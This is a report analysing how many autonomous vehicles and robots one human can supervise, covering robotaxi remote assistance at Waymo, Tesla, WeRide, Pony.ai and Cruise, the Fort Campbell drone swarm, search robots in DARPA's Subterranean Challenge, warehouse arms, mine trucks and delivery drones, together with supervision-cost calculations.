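Tesla's assistants have more power. Tesla's letter lists several commands they can send, including one that moves the car a short distance forwards or backwards at low speed. According to the letter, they can also take direct control as a last resort, but only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and they cannot drive it faster than 10 mph. Tesla says this lets them move a car out of an awkward position without waiting for field staff or emergency services.

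This counts as remote driving under the test that Shi and colleagues propose, because the person's input goes to the controls. All the other companies told Markey that their staff do not drive vehicles remotely, though Waymo has a small exception. If a car has stopped in the lane beside the hard shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained assistant could prompt it to move forwards at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle, until it is out of the traffic. Waymo says nobody has used this tool outside training.

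The speed limits matter because a car keeps moving during the delay in remote driving. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time a car covers about 1.3 metres at 10 mph and about 27 centimetres at 2 mph. Waymo reports typical one-way delays of 150 milliseconds from its American centres and 250 milliseconds from those in the Philippines, where about half its assistants work. Those delays are tolerable when an assistant answers a question about traffic cones, since the car does not need the answer to avoid a collision. Tesla gave Markey no figures for delay, although delay affects its remote driving more than any other company's.

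At the delivery company described earlier, remote driving saved far more technicians than it needed drivers. Tesla published neither its ratio nor how often its staff take control, so outsiders can't work out whether the same is true of its fleet. According to a regulatory filing described in Thubron's *Tesla says its US-based robotaxi support is better than Waymo's Philippines team*, Tesla's California service has human drivers in the cars as well as remote operators, so it needs more than one person per working vehicle.

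### Waymo's 70 assistants

Waymo long kept its staffing secret. At a Senate hearing in early February 2026, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, declined to say how many remote staff the company had, according to Futurism. Later that month, Waymo announced in *Advice, not control* (2026) that about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time, including the Event Response Team, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is about 43 vehicles per assistant.

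The 70 assistants are the number on duty at any one time. Waymo would need to employ roughly 345 to keep 70 working day and night, using the earlier allowance of about 4.9 employees per seat for shifts, leave and sickness. That would be about nine cars per assistant employed. Jalopnik mistook the number on duty for the total when it wrote in *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare* (September 2026) that Waymo employs only 70 assistants.

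The 3,000 vehicles are the whole fleet, including any that were charging, parked or under repair. Waymo didn't say how many were on the road, but its mileage allows an estimate. Its cars drive more than 4 million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles each hour. If they average 15 mph, including stops at traffic lights, about 1,600 are driving at a typical moment, or 23 for each assistant. An average of 12 mph would give 28 cars per assistant, and 20 mph would give 17. So the ratio for cars in motion is probably about half the published one. It will also change through the day, because traffic varies and Waymo plans its staffing by city and time of day.

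Waymo says in its letter that most of the people who keep its fleet running are not remote assistants. The others include mechanics, cleaners, charging staff and roadside crews. Jalopnik reported that each Waymo depot has about 70 workers, roughly as many as the remote assistants Waymo has on duty worldwide. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) reports that Waymo was operating in 13 metropolitan areas by September 2026. If Waymo had one such depot in each area, the depots alone would have about 910 workers, or one for every four cars. The real number could be higher or lower, because a large city may need several depots and a new depot may start with fewer workers. The depot worker whose account Jalopnik retold was employed by a contractor, so Waymo's payroll wouldn't show the full total.

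The 43 to 1 figure may also be out of date. Waymo's fleet had passed 3,800 vehicles by September, but people were still citing the staffing figure from February. If Waymo still had 70 assistants on duty, the ratio would be about 54 to 1. It would still be 43 to 1 if Waymo had increased the number on duty to about 89.

The ratio of supervisors to cars could rise or fall. Waymo told Markey that continuous software improvements had materially reduced requests per mile, and that it expected the decline to continue. But the company has expanded to many new places since February, when it served six cities. The Star reported in *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) that the cars keep meeting unexpected situations as the service spreads. The rate of requests could be falling in San Francisco but high in a city where service began last month, and a single ratio for the whole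 company would average the two.

### WeRide, Pony.ai and the Saudi exception

The Chinese company WeRide (2026) reported in a March 2026 earnings call that it had 40 cars per remote assistant by the end of 2025, up from 10 in 2024. Its chief executive gave the figure while discussing operations in China, where the company had more than 800 driverless taxis in commercial service and testing. If the ratio covers all of them, about 20 assistants were on duty. WeRide attributes part of the increase to simulation software that its engineers use to prepare the cars for rare situations, which lets the cars work in a larger operating domain with less remote help.

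A fourfold improvement in about a year is plausible, but it doesn't show that the cars needed help a quarter as often, because fleet growth alone can raise the ratio of cars to assistants. If a company has 20 cars and two assistants who are idle most of the day, its ratio is 10 to 1, and it can add many cars before it needs a third assistant.

WeRide and Waymo also may not be counting the same job. The newsletter Changing Lanes claims that WeRide and another Chinese operator, Baidu, drive their cars remotely, but WeRide calls the work remote assistance. If the newsletter is right, WeRide's 40 to 1 ratio includes work that Waymo would leave to its roadside crews, and the two companies' nearly equal ratios would not indicate equal performance.

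In Saudi Arabia, WeRide has one operator for every three cars, according to Elektroniktidningen (2026), a Swedish electronics magazine that drew on an industry newsletter's account of the March call. The magazine gives no reason for the difference, which could be due to the street environment, the newness of the service or a local rule.

The most likely explanation seems to be that the service is new. WeRide launched commercial rides in Riyadh in the last quarter of 2025, and in March 2026 it had about 200 vehicles in the whole Middle East, where its largest operation was in Abu Dhabi. Even a small service needs enough assistants to cover breaks. If it has two assistants and only six cars, the ratio is 3 cars to 1 assistant, however well the cars drive. A company is also likely to watch its cars more closely while it is still learning where they get stuck.

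The environment may also contribute, because software that works well in one place can handle local driving habits poorly in another. When Pony.ai, another Chinese operator, began working in Zagreb, it found that drivers there almost never slowed down when they had right of way, even near blind spots, and it trained a new version of its software to account for this. A local rule might also dictate staffing, though Elektroniktidningen mentions none. If the ratio rises steadily over the next year or two as WeRide adds cars on the same streets, that would suggest that neither the streets nor the law was the main obstacle.

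Elektroniktidningen reports that Pony.ai has 20 cars to 1 supervisor, but the company's later statements don't confirm that number. In Pony.ai's *Second Quarter 2026 Earnings Conference Call* (2026), its chief technology officer, Tiancheng Lou, said that the ratios for both remote assistance and ground staff had improved significantly, but gave neither. He said that the company needs three people per 100 driverless taxis to keep daily operations running, compared with 100 drivers for 100 ordinary taxis.

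Those three people probably don't include the remote assistants, unless the ratio has improved a lot. At 20 cars per assistant, a fleet of 100 cars needs five assistants. Lou's examples of the work, such as charging and parking, also suggest ground staff. He most likely meant three people at work at a time rather than three employees in total, because staffing even one post day and night takes nearly five employees. If so, both his figure and his comparison with taxi drivers leave out the effect of shifts.

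### The dispute over Cruise in 2023

Investors and the public had already argued over these numbers in the case of Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned by General Motors. In November 2023, shortly after Cruise took its driverless cars off the road following a serious accident in San Francisco, the New York Times reported that the company had about 1.5 operations workers per vehicle and that workers had to assist the cars every 2.5 to 5 miles. Many readers concluded that people were more or less driving the cars from an office.

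Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, replied that the cars received remote assistance only 2 to 4 per cent of the time. He added that many requests resolved themselves before anybody looked at them, and that others needed only a quick confirmation. Cruise told CNBC that a car started a remote session every four to five miles and that it had about one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars.

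These figures are compatible because the 1.5 workers per vehicle covered the whole operation, while the 15 or 20 to 1 covered a single job. A car that needs attention 2 to 4 per cent of the time would allow a fan-out of 25 to 50 if no car ever had to wait, or about 17 to 35 if assistants are busy no more than 70 per cent of the time. Cruise's ratio was at the low end of that range. If the cars averaged 12 mph, a session every four to five miles meant one every 20 to 25 minutes. With 3 per cent of the time in assistance, each session would have lasted about 40 seconds.

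Cruise's reply showed that its staff were not constantly driving the cars, but confirmed that the cars sent requests very often. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024. Cruise is still useful for comparison because it gave the frequency of requests, the share of time and the ratio together, so readers can check them against each other.

| Operator | Ratio | Period | Basis |
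|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | 15 to 20 to 1 | 2023 | Company statement to the press |
| WeRide, China | 10 to 1 | 2024 | Company earnings call |
| WeRide, China | 40 to 1 | End of 2025 | Company earnings call |
| WeRide, Saudi Arabia | 3 to 1 | Early 2026 | Press report |
| Pony.ai | 20 to 1 | Early 2026 | Press report |
| Waymo | About 43 to 1 | February 2026 | Calculated from company figures |

### How often do the cars need help?

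Markey asked seven companies how often their cars use remote assistance, per mile or per trip, and what share of those sessions change the car's driving plan. His office found that all seven refused to disclose how often people intervene. His office argues that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims about autonomy.

Some of the companies gave reasons. Waymo wrote that the raw number of requests is not important, since most of them need no human answer. May Mobility wrote that companies measure these things differently, so the numbers would not be comparable and could mislead. Both also objected that competitors could learn from the data.

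Waymo is right that a simple count of requests would make its cars look more dependent than they are. A company whose cars request help as a precaution will have a higher count than one whose cars wait until they are stuck, and may well be safer. But this is a reason to publish better numbers, such as how many requests people answered and how many answers changed the car's route. Markey had asked for the second number, and Waymo withheld it along with the rest. May Mobility's objection is also reasonable, but it applies at least as strongly to staffing ratios, which other companies quote to investors.

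Two fleets can have the same ratio of cars to remote assistants even if one fleet's cars need help much more often. Waymo's 70 assistants provide 70 hours of work in every hour, during which the fleet covers about 24,000 miles. If they spent all that time answering requests, they would have at most about 10.6 seconds for each mile. Working out how often the cars need an answer would also require knowing how busy the assistants are and how long each answer takes, and Waymo has published neither. Some in the industry would still prefer to rely on the ratio. Longport quotes Wang Haojun of Pony.ai as arguing that counting interventions is moot once there is no driver in the car, and that the size of the operation and the remote assistance ratio matter instead.

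| Share of time assistants are busy | Human time per mile | Distance between answers, at 30 seconds each | Distance between answers, at 2 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 seconds | 28 miles | 113 miles |
| 40% | 4.2 seconds | 7 miles | 28 miles |
| 70% | 7.4 seconds | 4 miles | 16 miles |

Every row corresponds to a ratio of 43 to 1. The cars need a person about every four miles in one extreme case, much as Cruise's did, and less than once every 100 miles in the other. Waymo says exchanges typically take seconds, which makes the last column less likely for ordinary requests. But its assistants also deal with collisions and sleeping passengers, so the average exchange could take much longer than the typical one.

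A company can also raise its ratio without improving its cars, for instance by letting them wait longer for help, as the pavement robots showed. A company that keeps spare assistants for emergencies will have a lower ratio and appear less advanced. Waymo needed more spare capacity in December 2025, when a blackout in San Francisco overwhelmed its assistants with requests.

Motional came closest to describing a trend. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 but only about 6 per cent by 2026, because the cars had become better at changing lanes and going around obstacles. The total number of remote interactions fell by about 89 per cent if other kinds of request stayed as frequent, and by less if they became more common, but it is impossible to tell from the shares alone which happened.

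Markey also asked for any internal policy on the number of vehicles per assistant. None of the letters includes one. Waymo listed its ratio as confidential but gave the numbers of assistants and cars in the same letter.

Zoox's letter describes the nearest thing to a staffing rule. The company, which runs driverless taxis without conventional controls, tracks in real time how busy its assistants are. If they become too busy, it brings in more assistants, passes work to another centre or reduces the number of taxis available. This seems more sensible than a fixed ratio, because it allows fewer cars per person on days when each car needs more help. Its weakness is that it can be slow to reduce the workload. Zoox can stop accepting new passengers within moments, but the cars already on the road will still need help until they finish their trips.

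Autonomy figures for pavement delivery robots are also ambiguous. Starship Technologies, whose robots deliver food and groceries in towns and on university campuses, has described them as 99 per cent autonomous. If that means 99 per cent of the time, each robot needs a person for 36 seconds an hour, and one person who is busy 70 per cent of the time could support 70 robots. If it means 99 per cent of the distance, that person could support far fewer, because a robot stuck at a kerb covers no distance while somebody works out how to free it.

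## Why do some field robots need several people each, when one person has supervised a hundred?

Rescue and bomb-disposal teams often need two or more people for each robot. In November 2021, at the US Army's Fort Campbell, one person commanded a swarm of about a hundred robots. The swarm's robots were not especially capable, and many were cheap off-the-shelf drones. The difference in staffing comes mostly from how people gave orders, how much losing a robot mattered, how hard the decisions were and who counted as a supervisor.

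### When safety takes more people than robots

Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, who had studied rescue teams training with robots, argued for large crews in *The Safe Human-Robot Ratio* (2010). They objected that other researchers tended to neglect safety and to treat having few people per robot as a goal in itself. Viganò and Sempreboni, who quote this objection in *Gnirut* (2018), write that work such as rescue, mine clearance and bomb disposal usually requires two to five people per robot.

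The rule usually cited from Murphy and Burke's chapter is:

people = vehicles + payloads + 1

A payload is the equipment a vehicle carries to do its job. One drone with one camera therefore needs 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 people. In a typical crew, the pilot flies the drone and keeps it clear of obstacles. The payload operator interprets the camera picture and asks for a closer look when needed. The third person is responsible for safety and watches for anything the other two may miss, such as a helicopter, a power line or a rescuer walking under the drone.

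These jobs are hard to combine because they require people to look in different places. Someone searching a screen for a hand in the rubble cannot also watch the sky.

The rule allows almost no saving from scale. Two drones with one camera each need five people in total, and ten need 21, so a team always needs at least two people per drone. The rule in this form also has no term for how well a drone flies itself, whereas in the fan-out formula one person can run more robots if the robots are more independent. The rule therefore suits machines that need a pilot, in places where a crash could hurt somebody. Viganò and Sempreboni thought in 2018 that better autonomy had already made five robots per person possible for all kinds of tasks.

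### One supervisor underground

The Subterranean Challenge, run by the American defence research agency DARPA, forced teams to manage with far fewer people. In the final, in September 2021, only one person on each team could communicate with the robots during a run. The robots searched tunnels, caves and underground city spaces for objects such as backpacks, mobile phones and mannequins representing survivors. A team scored a point for each object it identified correctly and located to within 5 metres.

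*Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (Biggie, Rush and colleagues, 2023) describes the system used by the University of Colorado's Team MARBLE, which finished third. The team fielded two four-legged Spot robots and two wheeled Huskies. It planned to send the Spots in first to explore, followed by the Huskies, which could each drop six radio beacons to extend the network.

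MARBLE expected its robots to lose radio contact, so it designed them to work without help. A robot that stopped whenever it needed instructions might be stuck waiting out of range. Each robot therefore chose its own routes, kept exploring while out of range and passed on its findings when it regained contact.

The supervisor watched a shared map that showed where each robot was and where it was headed, and could give a robot a new destination or steer it by joystick. During the 60-minute prize run, the supervisor intervened in these ways only five times. If all four robots ran for the full hour, that is one intervention for every 48 minutes of robot operation.

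The supervisor also had to check the objects the robots reported. The screen showed a picture, a position and the software's confidence for each object, and the supervisor could correct the type or position before submitting the report. This checking mattered because the rules limited guessing. In the final prize run, a team could submit only 45 reports for 40 hidden objects (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022, *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*).

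One person may be able to supervise more than four such robots. MARBLE's supervisor rarely had to steer, so steering probably didn't limit the size of the fleet. The robots were complex, each with a laser scanner, several cameras and powerful computers, and five team members had limited time to set them up at the entrance. The robots' complexity and the limited setup time would both tend to keep a fleet small, even if its supervisor could handle more robots.

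### What a supervisor adds to a search

Robinson and colleagues tested how much the supervisor's directions help. They worked with the team from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. The team had tied for the top score in the final and placed second on a tie-break.

Robinson and colleagues began with records of four one-hour runs in natural caves in Queensland. Over the four hours, the operators had steered robots directly for less than nine minutes, mostly to send them to new areas. The teams found 16 of 44 objects, two of which the operator spotted by inspecting the map. Because people had intervened so little, the researchers wondered whether the robots needed directing at all.

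They then ran twelve 30-minute missions at a test site in Brisbane, each with three or four ground robots and 16 hidden objects. In six missions, the operator could steer robots, set destinations or mark areas to search first. In the other six, the operator sent the robots to a common starting point and then had to leave them alone, even if one was stuck or about to enter ground the operator knew it would struggle to cross. The two operators had each done about 100 earlier runs.

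| | Operator could direct the robots | Robots explored alone |
|---|---|---|
| Objects found, out of 96 | 90 | 81 |
| Ground covered | 17,714 m² | 15,937 m² |
| Distance travelled | 9,455 m | 8,324 m |
| Average time to first detection | 2 min 24 s | 3 min 2 s |
| Average delay before the operator looked at a detection | 1 min 43 s | 1 min 8 s |
| Average time from looking to submitting | 1 min 41 s | 31 s |

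The operators' directions helped only a little. Two of the nine extra objects hardly count, because in one mission the unaided robots' last two finds arrived after time had run out. In the final pair of missions, all 16 objects were found four minutes sooner with the unaided robots than with the directed ones.

Much of the benefit of having an operator came from rare situations that the robots handled badly. On one course, a new obstacle left only a narrow gap, and the unaided robots got stuck in an area where they could find little new ground. In the matching mission, the operator got the robots past the same place. On ordinary ground, missions with and without an operator scored similarly. A person may contribute almost nothing for several runs and then save a large part of the next one, and an average over six missions tends to hide this.

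The operators rated the missions in which they directed the robots as significantly more demanding, and took longer to deal with the robots' reports. Some of the delay may be due to the order of the missions. Each operator directed the robots on the first run and then repeated the course without directing them, so the objects were probably more familiar the second time.

People still supervised the runs without direction. The detection software produced many false alarms because it had to avoid missing real objects, so a person confirmed every find. A safety observer with an emergency stop also followed each robot. Including the operator, that made four people for three robots, even though these were the most independent robots in the study.

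### One commander and a hundred vehicles

The Fort Campbell swarm belonged to another DARPA programme, OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), which developed swarms of ground and air robots for military operations in cities. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023), Adams, Hamell and Walker firmly conclude that one person can.

The commander worked indoors and could not see the real vehicles. A virtual-reality headset displayed a model of the training town. Before each mission, the team planned it in phases and could test the plan in simulation. The commander then started a phase or gave a new order, such as to survey the outside of a building. Software called the dispatcher could choose nearby vehicles with suitable cameras, and each vehicle planned its own route. A drone with a low battery could swap places with another. Mobility Engineering Technology's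 *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* quotes Adams comparing the commander to an American football quarterback, who picks a play and adjusts it slightly.

Adams and colleagues measured the commander's workload with wearable sensors that recorded heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, and with a meter that recorded noise in the room. An algorithm combined these signals into a score every five seconds, and the researchers counted a score of 60 or more as overload. Of 12,181 scores from twelve shifts, 377 (about 3 per cent) reached that level, equivalent to roughly half an hour of overload in 17 hours, spread over eight of the shifts.

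The overload clustered in a few difficult periods. On the day official visitors watched, the team tried to keep as many vehicles moving as possible. The commander was overloaded in 16 per cent of scores during the 35-minute demonstration and in about 5 per cent over the rest of the shift. The longest spell of overload lasted 3 minutes 35 seconds. It came after most of the visitors had left, while the commander was trying to work out how many vehicles were still active, how many the exercise's simulated enemies had disabled and how many drones needed new batteries. The day's highest score also came while the commander was working out what had happened to blocked and returning vehicles. Understanding the situation seems to have been harder than giving the orders, as Olsen and Goodrich suspected of robots in general.

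The number of drones in the air did not predict workload well. The next day, the wind was strong and the communications network kept failing, so the commander launched only two drones at first. The display did not show the order, the commander had to repair the software on the spot, and the workload score rose into the overload range.

A newly trained operator could not have repaired the display. Only two people served as commander, and both had helped to develop the system since 2017. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that the measurements had other weaknesses, since the noise meter failed repeatedly and stress could raise the scores. They also could not track the commander's eyes inside the headset, so they used a model to estimate the visual part of the workload, which one of the commanders considered the largest part of the job.

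The figure of 100 also needs qualifying because it includes simulated vehicles. On the main days, the team had between 81 and 93 real vehicles and added simulated ones to raise the total. Simulated vehicles are easier to command because, unlike real ones, they always carry out their orders. On the visitors' day, the commander sent out 74 different real vehicles during the demonstration and 103 vehicles over the whole shift, including simulated ones, though fewer were working at any one moment. The largest swarm had 140 real vehicles and 60 simulated ones, but the two commanders ran that shift together.

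The study is good evidence that a highly trained person can direct a swarm of this size without being overloaded most of the time. It doesn't show whether the mission would have gone better or worse with a smaller swarm or a second commander, because Adams and colleagues did not set out to compare them. According to Mobility Engineering Technology, Adams describes the work as a first step towards having one person operate very large numbers of delivery drones.

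### One order for many robots

One person can supervise that many robots by commanding them in groups. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) describes the system built by Northrop Grumman, the other main team in OFFSET, and explains how the effort of command grows with the number of robots. If each robot needs its own orders, twice as many robots take twice the effort. Robots that must coordinate closely can take even more. For example, someone using two robots to push the corners of a box has to keep switching between them to hold the box straight. But if one order covers a whole group and software divides up the work, a larger group may take hardly any more effort.

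Earlier research cited by Taranta and colleagues found that one person could run about eight to twelve robots at a time. One Northrop Grumman operator controlled 174 vehicles, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground, by giving orders to groups of them.

Group orders don't help with problems that affect only one robot. Suppose, for example, that an order takes two minutes to give and the robots need a new one every 20 minutes. Suppose also that each robot has a problem once an hour that takes two minutes to fix.

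| How the person works | Time on orders, per robot per hour | Time on problems, per robot per hour | Robots per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| One order per robot | 6 minutes | 2 minutes | 7 |
| One order per 20 robots | 18 seconds | 2 minutes | 26 |
| One order per 20 robots, and robots in trouble go home | 18 seconds | 6 seconds | 150 |

Grouping the robots raises the number one person can supervise from 7 to 26. That number cannot exceed 30 while each robot needs two minutes of individual help an hour, even if one order covers the entire swarm. It rises to 150 if the person no longer solves the robots' problems, but spends six seconds sending a robot home when it has a problem and lets another robot take over its work.

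The commanders at Fort Campbell worked much like this. Blocked vehicles first tried to free themselves. If that failed, the commander could "nudge" the vehicle, moving it a set distance before it planned a new route, or order it back to the launch area. Adams and colleagues report that workload tended to rise more when a commander picked particular vehicles for a task than when the software chose them.

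Some problems still require a closer look at a single robot. Northrop Grumman gave much of that work to a separate "swarm health engineer", who monitored the network and individual robots and fixed faults remotely. The operator could pass a troublesome robot to the engineer and keep commanding the rest.

### When losing a robot is acceptable

A commander can send robots home, or give them up, only if the mission can spare them. The vehicles that Adams and colleagues used cost about $750 to $3,900 each, and many could do the same tasks. The exercise's planners also assumed heavy losses, and simulated enemies and explosives put large numbers of vehicles out of action. Disabled drones then flew back by themselves, while disabled ground robots drove to a "medic" that could revive them, or returned to the launch area if nobody had found one.

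A team with three robots in a collapsed building has no spare robots. If one gets stuck, the team loses a third of its search capacity, and the robot may also block the only way in. Someone then has good reason to spend ten minutes freeing it, and the other two robots may have to wait.

The danger to people matters even more. Murphy and Burke's rule would require 201 people for 100 drones with one camera each. The OFFSET teams needed far fewer people at the controls, partly because they could restrict who was on the ground. Visitors had to stay in safe areas, and a staff member walked through the launch area to revive vehicles only after many of the drones had returned. These precautions greatly reduced the chance that a falling drone would hit someone, so no commander had to watch each drone for that reason.

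A rescue team cannot clear a disaster site in the same way, because the survivors it is looking for may be trapped under the flight path. Firefighters and relatives may also be moving around below. Even a cheap drone can injure someone, so the supervision a robot needs doesn't depend only on its price.

### Reading a label and recognising a survivor

The swarm also had easier things to recognise. DARPA marked buildings, enemies and targets with AprilTags, printed patterns similar to QR codes that software can read from a camera image. Once a robot had read a tag, it could look up what the tag stood for and respond automatically. The commander decided what the swarm should do about a target, but did not have to judge whether a blurred shape was a target.

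In the Subterranean Challenge, the robots looked for ordinary objects in dark and unfamiliar places, so a person had to confirm what they found. Adding robots can mean more pictures to check, even if nobody has to steer them. CSIRO's team recognised that too many reports would overwhelm its operator, so for the final it programmed the robots to track objects they had already seen. This greatly reduced the number of reports without making the detectors less sensitive.

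Disaster images can be harder still, because someone studying a damaged building may have to decide whether a wall will hold or whether a patch of cloth belongs to a person. One person can give several drones the same order to search a street, but has to judge each image separately because each shows a different place. Under Murphy and Burke's rule, the payload operator does this work.

Difficult driving has a similar effect. Scholtz, in *The Effect of Situation Awareness Acquisition in Determining the Ratio of Operators*, examined how long people took to help semi-autonomous off-road vehicles, including the time to understand the situation. She concluded that one operator could feasibly control two such vehicles in dry or wooded country. Giving one order to a whole group would not have saved much of that time, because the operator still has to understand the ground around the vehicle in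 trouble.

### Who the ratio leaves out

The swarm figures include only the person giving orders, while Murphy and Burke's rule includes everyone needed to operate the robots safely. This difference explains much of the apparent gap between 100 robots per person and three people per robot.

Adams and colleagues describe several other people working during the missions. Safety spotters stood in the field, and others looked after the vehicles and changed batteries. A team member set up the dispatcher in a separate area, and the off-shift commander often helped lay out the vehicles beforehand. The experimenter relayed messages between the commander and the rest of the team. Adams and colleagues do not give a total, so nobody can calculate a ratio for the whole operation from their figure.

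Northrop Grumman's team divided the work into five roles, based partly on how much one person could handle. A swarm commander set the objectives and changed the plan as the mission developed, but did not control the robots. The swarm operator turned the plan into orders, and the health engineer dealt with faults. In the field, an operations officer organised safety, launches and recovery, and a support crew did the physical work. The 174 to 1 ratio counts only the operator. If one person filled each of the first three roles, the ratio was 58 to 1, not counting the field staff.

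Changing batteries alone can require a large crew. The drones in Adams and colleagues' study could fly for only 10 to 20 minutes. Suppose a team wants to keep 100 drones flying on batteries that last 15 minutes, and each change takes one person a minute. Changing 400 batteries an hour is full-time work for seven people. With the commander, that makes eight people for 100 drones, or 12.5 drones per person, not counting anyone to watch for bystanders or repair a broken propeller.

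Taranta and colleagues expect robots to need less field support as the technology matures. They attribute the field officer's role partly to short battery life and the safety requirements of testing. Better batteries would remove much of the handling, but they would reduce a rescue team's staffing less, since its safety officer is there because of the people on the ground.

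## What does supervision cost in a controlled site and in the open?

Operators and regulators report that one person supervises roughly 10 to 50 warehouse robots, mining trucks or delivery drones. If a supervisor costs $30 an hour, supervision costs between 60 cents and $3 for each hour a machine works. Supervision on open streets can cost as little, but it costs $10 or more an hour per machine when one person can supervise only two or three. Above about 20 machines per person, a company usually gains more by avoiding breakdowns, delays and accidents than by raising the ratio further.

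### The cost formula

The basic calculation is a single division:

supervision cost per machine-hour = hourly cost of a supervisor / supervision ratio

The $30 in the table below is an illustrative figure for everything the employer pays to keep one person on duty for an hour.

| Ratio | Supervision cost per machine-hour | Saving compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | $30.00 | |
| 3 to 1 | $10.00 | $20.00 |
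| 20 to 1 | $1.50 | $8.50 |
| 40 to 1 | $0.75 | $0.75 |
| 80 to 1 | About $0.38 | About $0.38 |

Doubling the number of robots per supervisor always halves the cost of supervision per machine-hour, but each added robot saves less than the one before. Giving a fourth robot to someone who supervises three saves $2.50 per machine-hour, while giving a forty-first to someone who supervises forty saves less than 2 cents. At 40 to 1, supervision costs 75 cents per machine-hour, so a company could save no more than that even if its machines never needed a supervisor again.

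For a driverless taxi averaging 12 mph, supervision would cost 83 cents a mile with three taxis per supervisor and about 6 cents with 40. Doubling that to 80 taxis would save only 3 cents more. The Daily Upside's *The Gig's Up* cites Goldman Sachs estimates that a ride with a human driver costs about $2 a mile, while owning and running a car costs as little as 77 cents, less than supervision alone at three taxis per supervisor.

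### Warehouse picking robots

Plus One Robotics, a Texas company, makes software for robot arms that sort parcels and pick goods out of containers. Each arm works in very predictable surroundings. It stays in one place, the goods come to it, and it repeats the same task all day. The goods are harder to control. According to Vision Systems Design's *AI-Driven Robots Handle High-Speed Logistics Sorting and Depalletizing*, warehouses constantly receive new shapes and types of package.

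The robot sometimes comes across an item that it doesn't recognise or that is partly hidden. According to Logistics Matters' *Supervised autonomy*, it then contacts a "crew chief" in Texas, who sees what the robot senses and shows it the correct pick. This is remote assistance, and the same crew chief can help robots in many warehouses.

In Plus One Robotics' *A Day in the Life of a Crew Chief*, an employee claims to control 20 or more robots at once. The company also claims that its crew chiefs solve problems within seconds. Neither claim includes the average number of robots per person over a shift.

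Still, one crew chief could plausibly supervise 20 robots even if they need help often. Suppose each answer takes 10 seconds and the chief spends 70 per cent of the time answering. The chief can then give 252 answers an hour, or about 13 for each robot. If each robot makes 600 picks an hour, it can ask for help with about one pick in 48.

A warehouse with only three robots normally couldn't benefit from a ratio of 20 robots to one supervisor, because it can't employ a fraction of a person. Plus One gets around this by selling round-the-clock supervision as a service, as Robotics 24/7 describes, so small sites share the same staff. But someone on site still has to pick up dropped parcels.

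### Driverless trucks in mines

The mining company Rio Tinto runs more than 360 driverless trucks in the Pilbara, a remote part of Western Australia. The BBC's *Up close with the 300 tonne driverless trucks* describes one of its iron ore mines, Greater Nammuldi, where more than 50 of these trucks follow set routes inside a gated zone. Before a vehicle with a driver can enter, it must have a high-accuracy GPS unit, and a controller must confirm by radio that it appears in the mine's computer system. The system then surrounds it with a virtual bubble, and the driverless trucks slow down or stop to keep clear. The few trucks that still have drivers work in a separate part of the mine.

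In ECD Online's *Rio Tinto deploys driverless trucks*, a manager explains that the company also mapped the whole mine and put the map into a system that calculates how the trucks should move.

The controllers work in Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away. The BBC reports about one controller for every 25 driverless trucks, or $1.20 per truck-hour at the illustrative wage. If the ratio applies to the whole fleet, 14 or 15 controllers are on duty at a time. They monitor and coordinate the trucks and respond to problems, so their job is broader than a crew chief's. Robin Burgess-Limerick, who studies human factors in mining at the University of Queensland, told the BBC that their workload can become overwhelming.

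The ratio of one person per 25 trucks counts only the staff in Perth. Around 400 people are at Greater Nammuldi at any time, though a mine with ordinary trucks would need most of them too. Mining Technology reports that driverless trucks created two new jobs, central controller and pit controller. Any pit controllers who work at the mine would be in addition to the staff in Perth.

Even this mine isn't completely predictable. The BBC's reporter saw rough roads stop a couple of trucks, and trucks have lost traction on wet roads. If a rock falls off one truck, the next truck detects it and stops.

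### Delivery drones on planned routes

Delivery drones avoid most of the difficulties of a street by flying over it. Pilots at Wing, a drone company owned by Alphabet, supervise flights from remote centres. According to Wing, its software plans the routes, checks the condition of the aircraft and flags problems, and individual flights need no human interaction. Dallas Innovates' *Wing's New Remote Operations Center Is Air Traffic Control for Its Drones* reports that one centre in Texas helped manage flights from two local sites and from a town in Virginia. The Texas sites delivered to selected neighbourhoods within four miles.

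Wing says its pilots oversee multiple flights at once, which is too vague to calculate a cost from. The chief executive of Matternet, a competitor, told DroneDJ (2023) that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, had allowed the company to fly 20 drones per pilot. Two years earlier, it had applied for permission to fly three per pilot. According to DroneDJ, experts such as the consulting firm McKinsey think drone delivery needs a ratio of 20 to 1 to become more competitive than other kinds of transport.

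If each delivery takes 15 minutes of flying, a pilot who costs $30 an hour adds $2.50 to the cost of a delivery when supervising 3 drones at once, about 38 cents with 20 drones, and 15 cents with 50. Most of the saving therefore comes from reaching 20 drones per pilot, which is consistent with McKinsey's threshold.

The FAA has allowed higher ratios under strict conditions. Its *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) for Wing permitted up to 50 drones per pilot between May and August 2025. The drones had to follow preplanned routes inside an electronic boundary, at a site open only to people taking part in the operation. Each drone also needed an independent system to bring it down safely if the control link failed. These conditions rule out flying to a customer's garden, so the 50-to-1 limit does not apply to Wing's deliveries.

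The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) for Zipline, another drone company, allows up to 10 drones per pilot until July 2027, again on restricted land and without carrying goods for payment. Observers must continuously watch the sky for at least two miles around the drones. If that took two observers, the operation would need three people for 10 drones, and their combined cost would be $9 per drone-hour, compared with $3 for the pilot alone.

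| Setting | Ratio | Basis | Supervision cost per machine-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse arms, Plus One | 20 or more to 1 | Company claim | $1.50 or less |
| Mine trucks, Rio Tinto | About 25 to 1 | Press report | $1.20 |
| Drones, Matternet | Up to 20 to 1 | Company's account of its permission | $1.50 |
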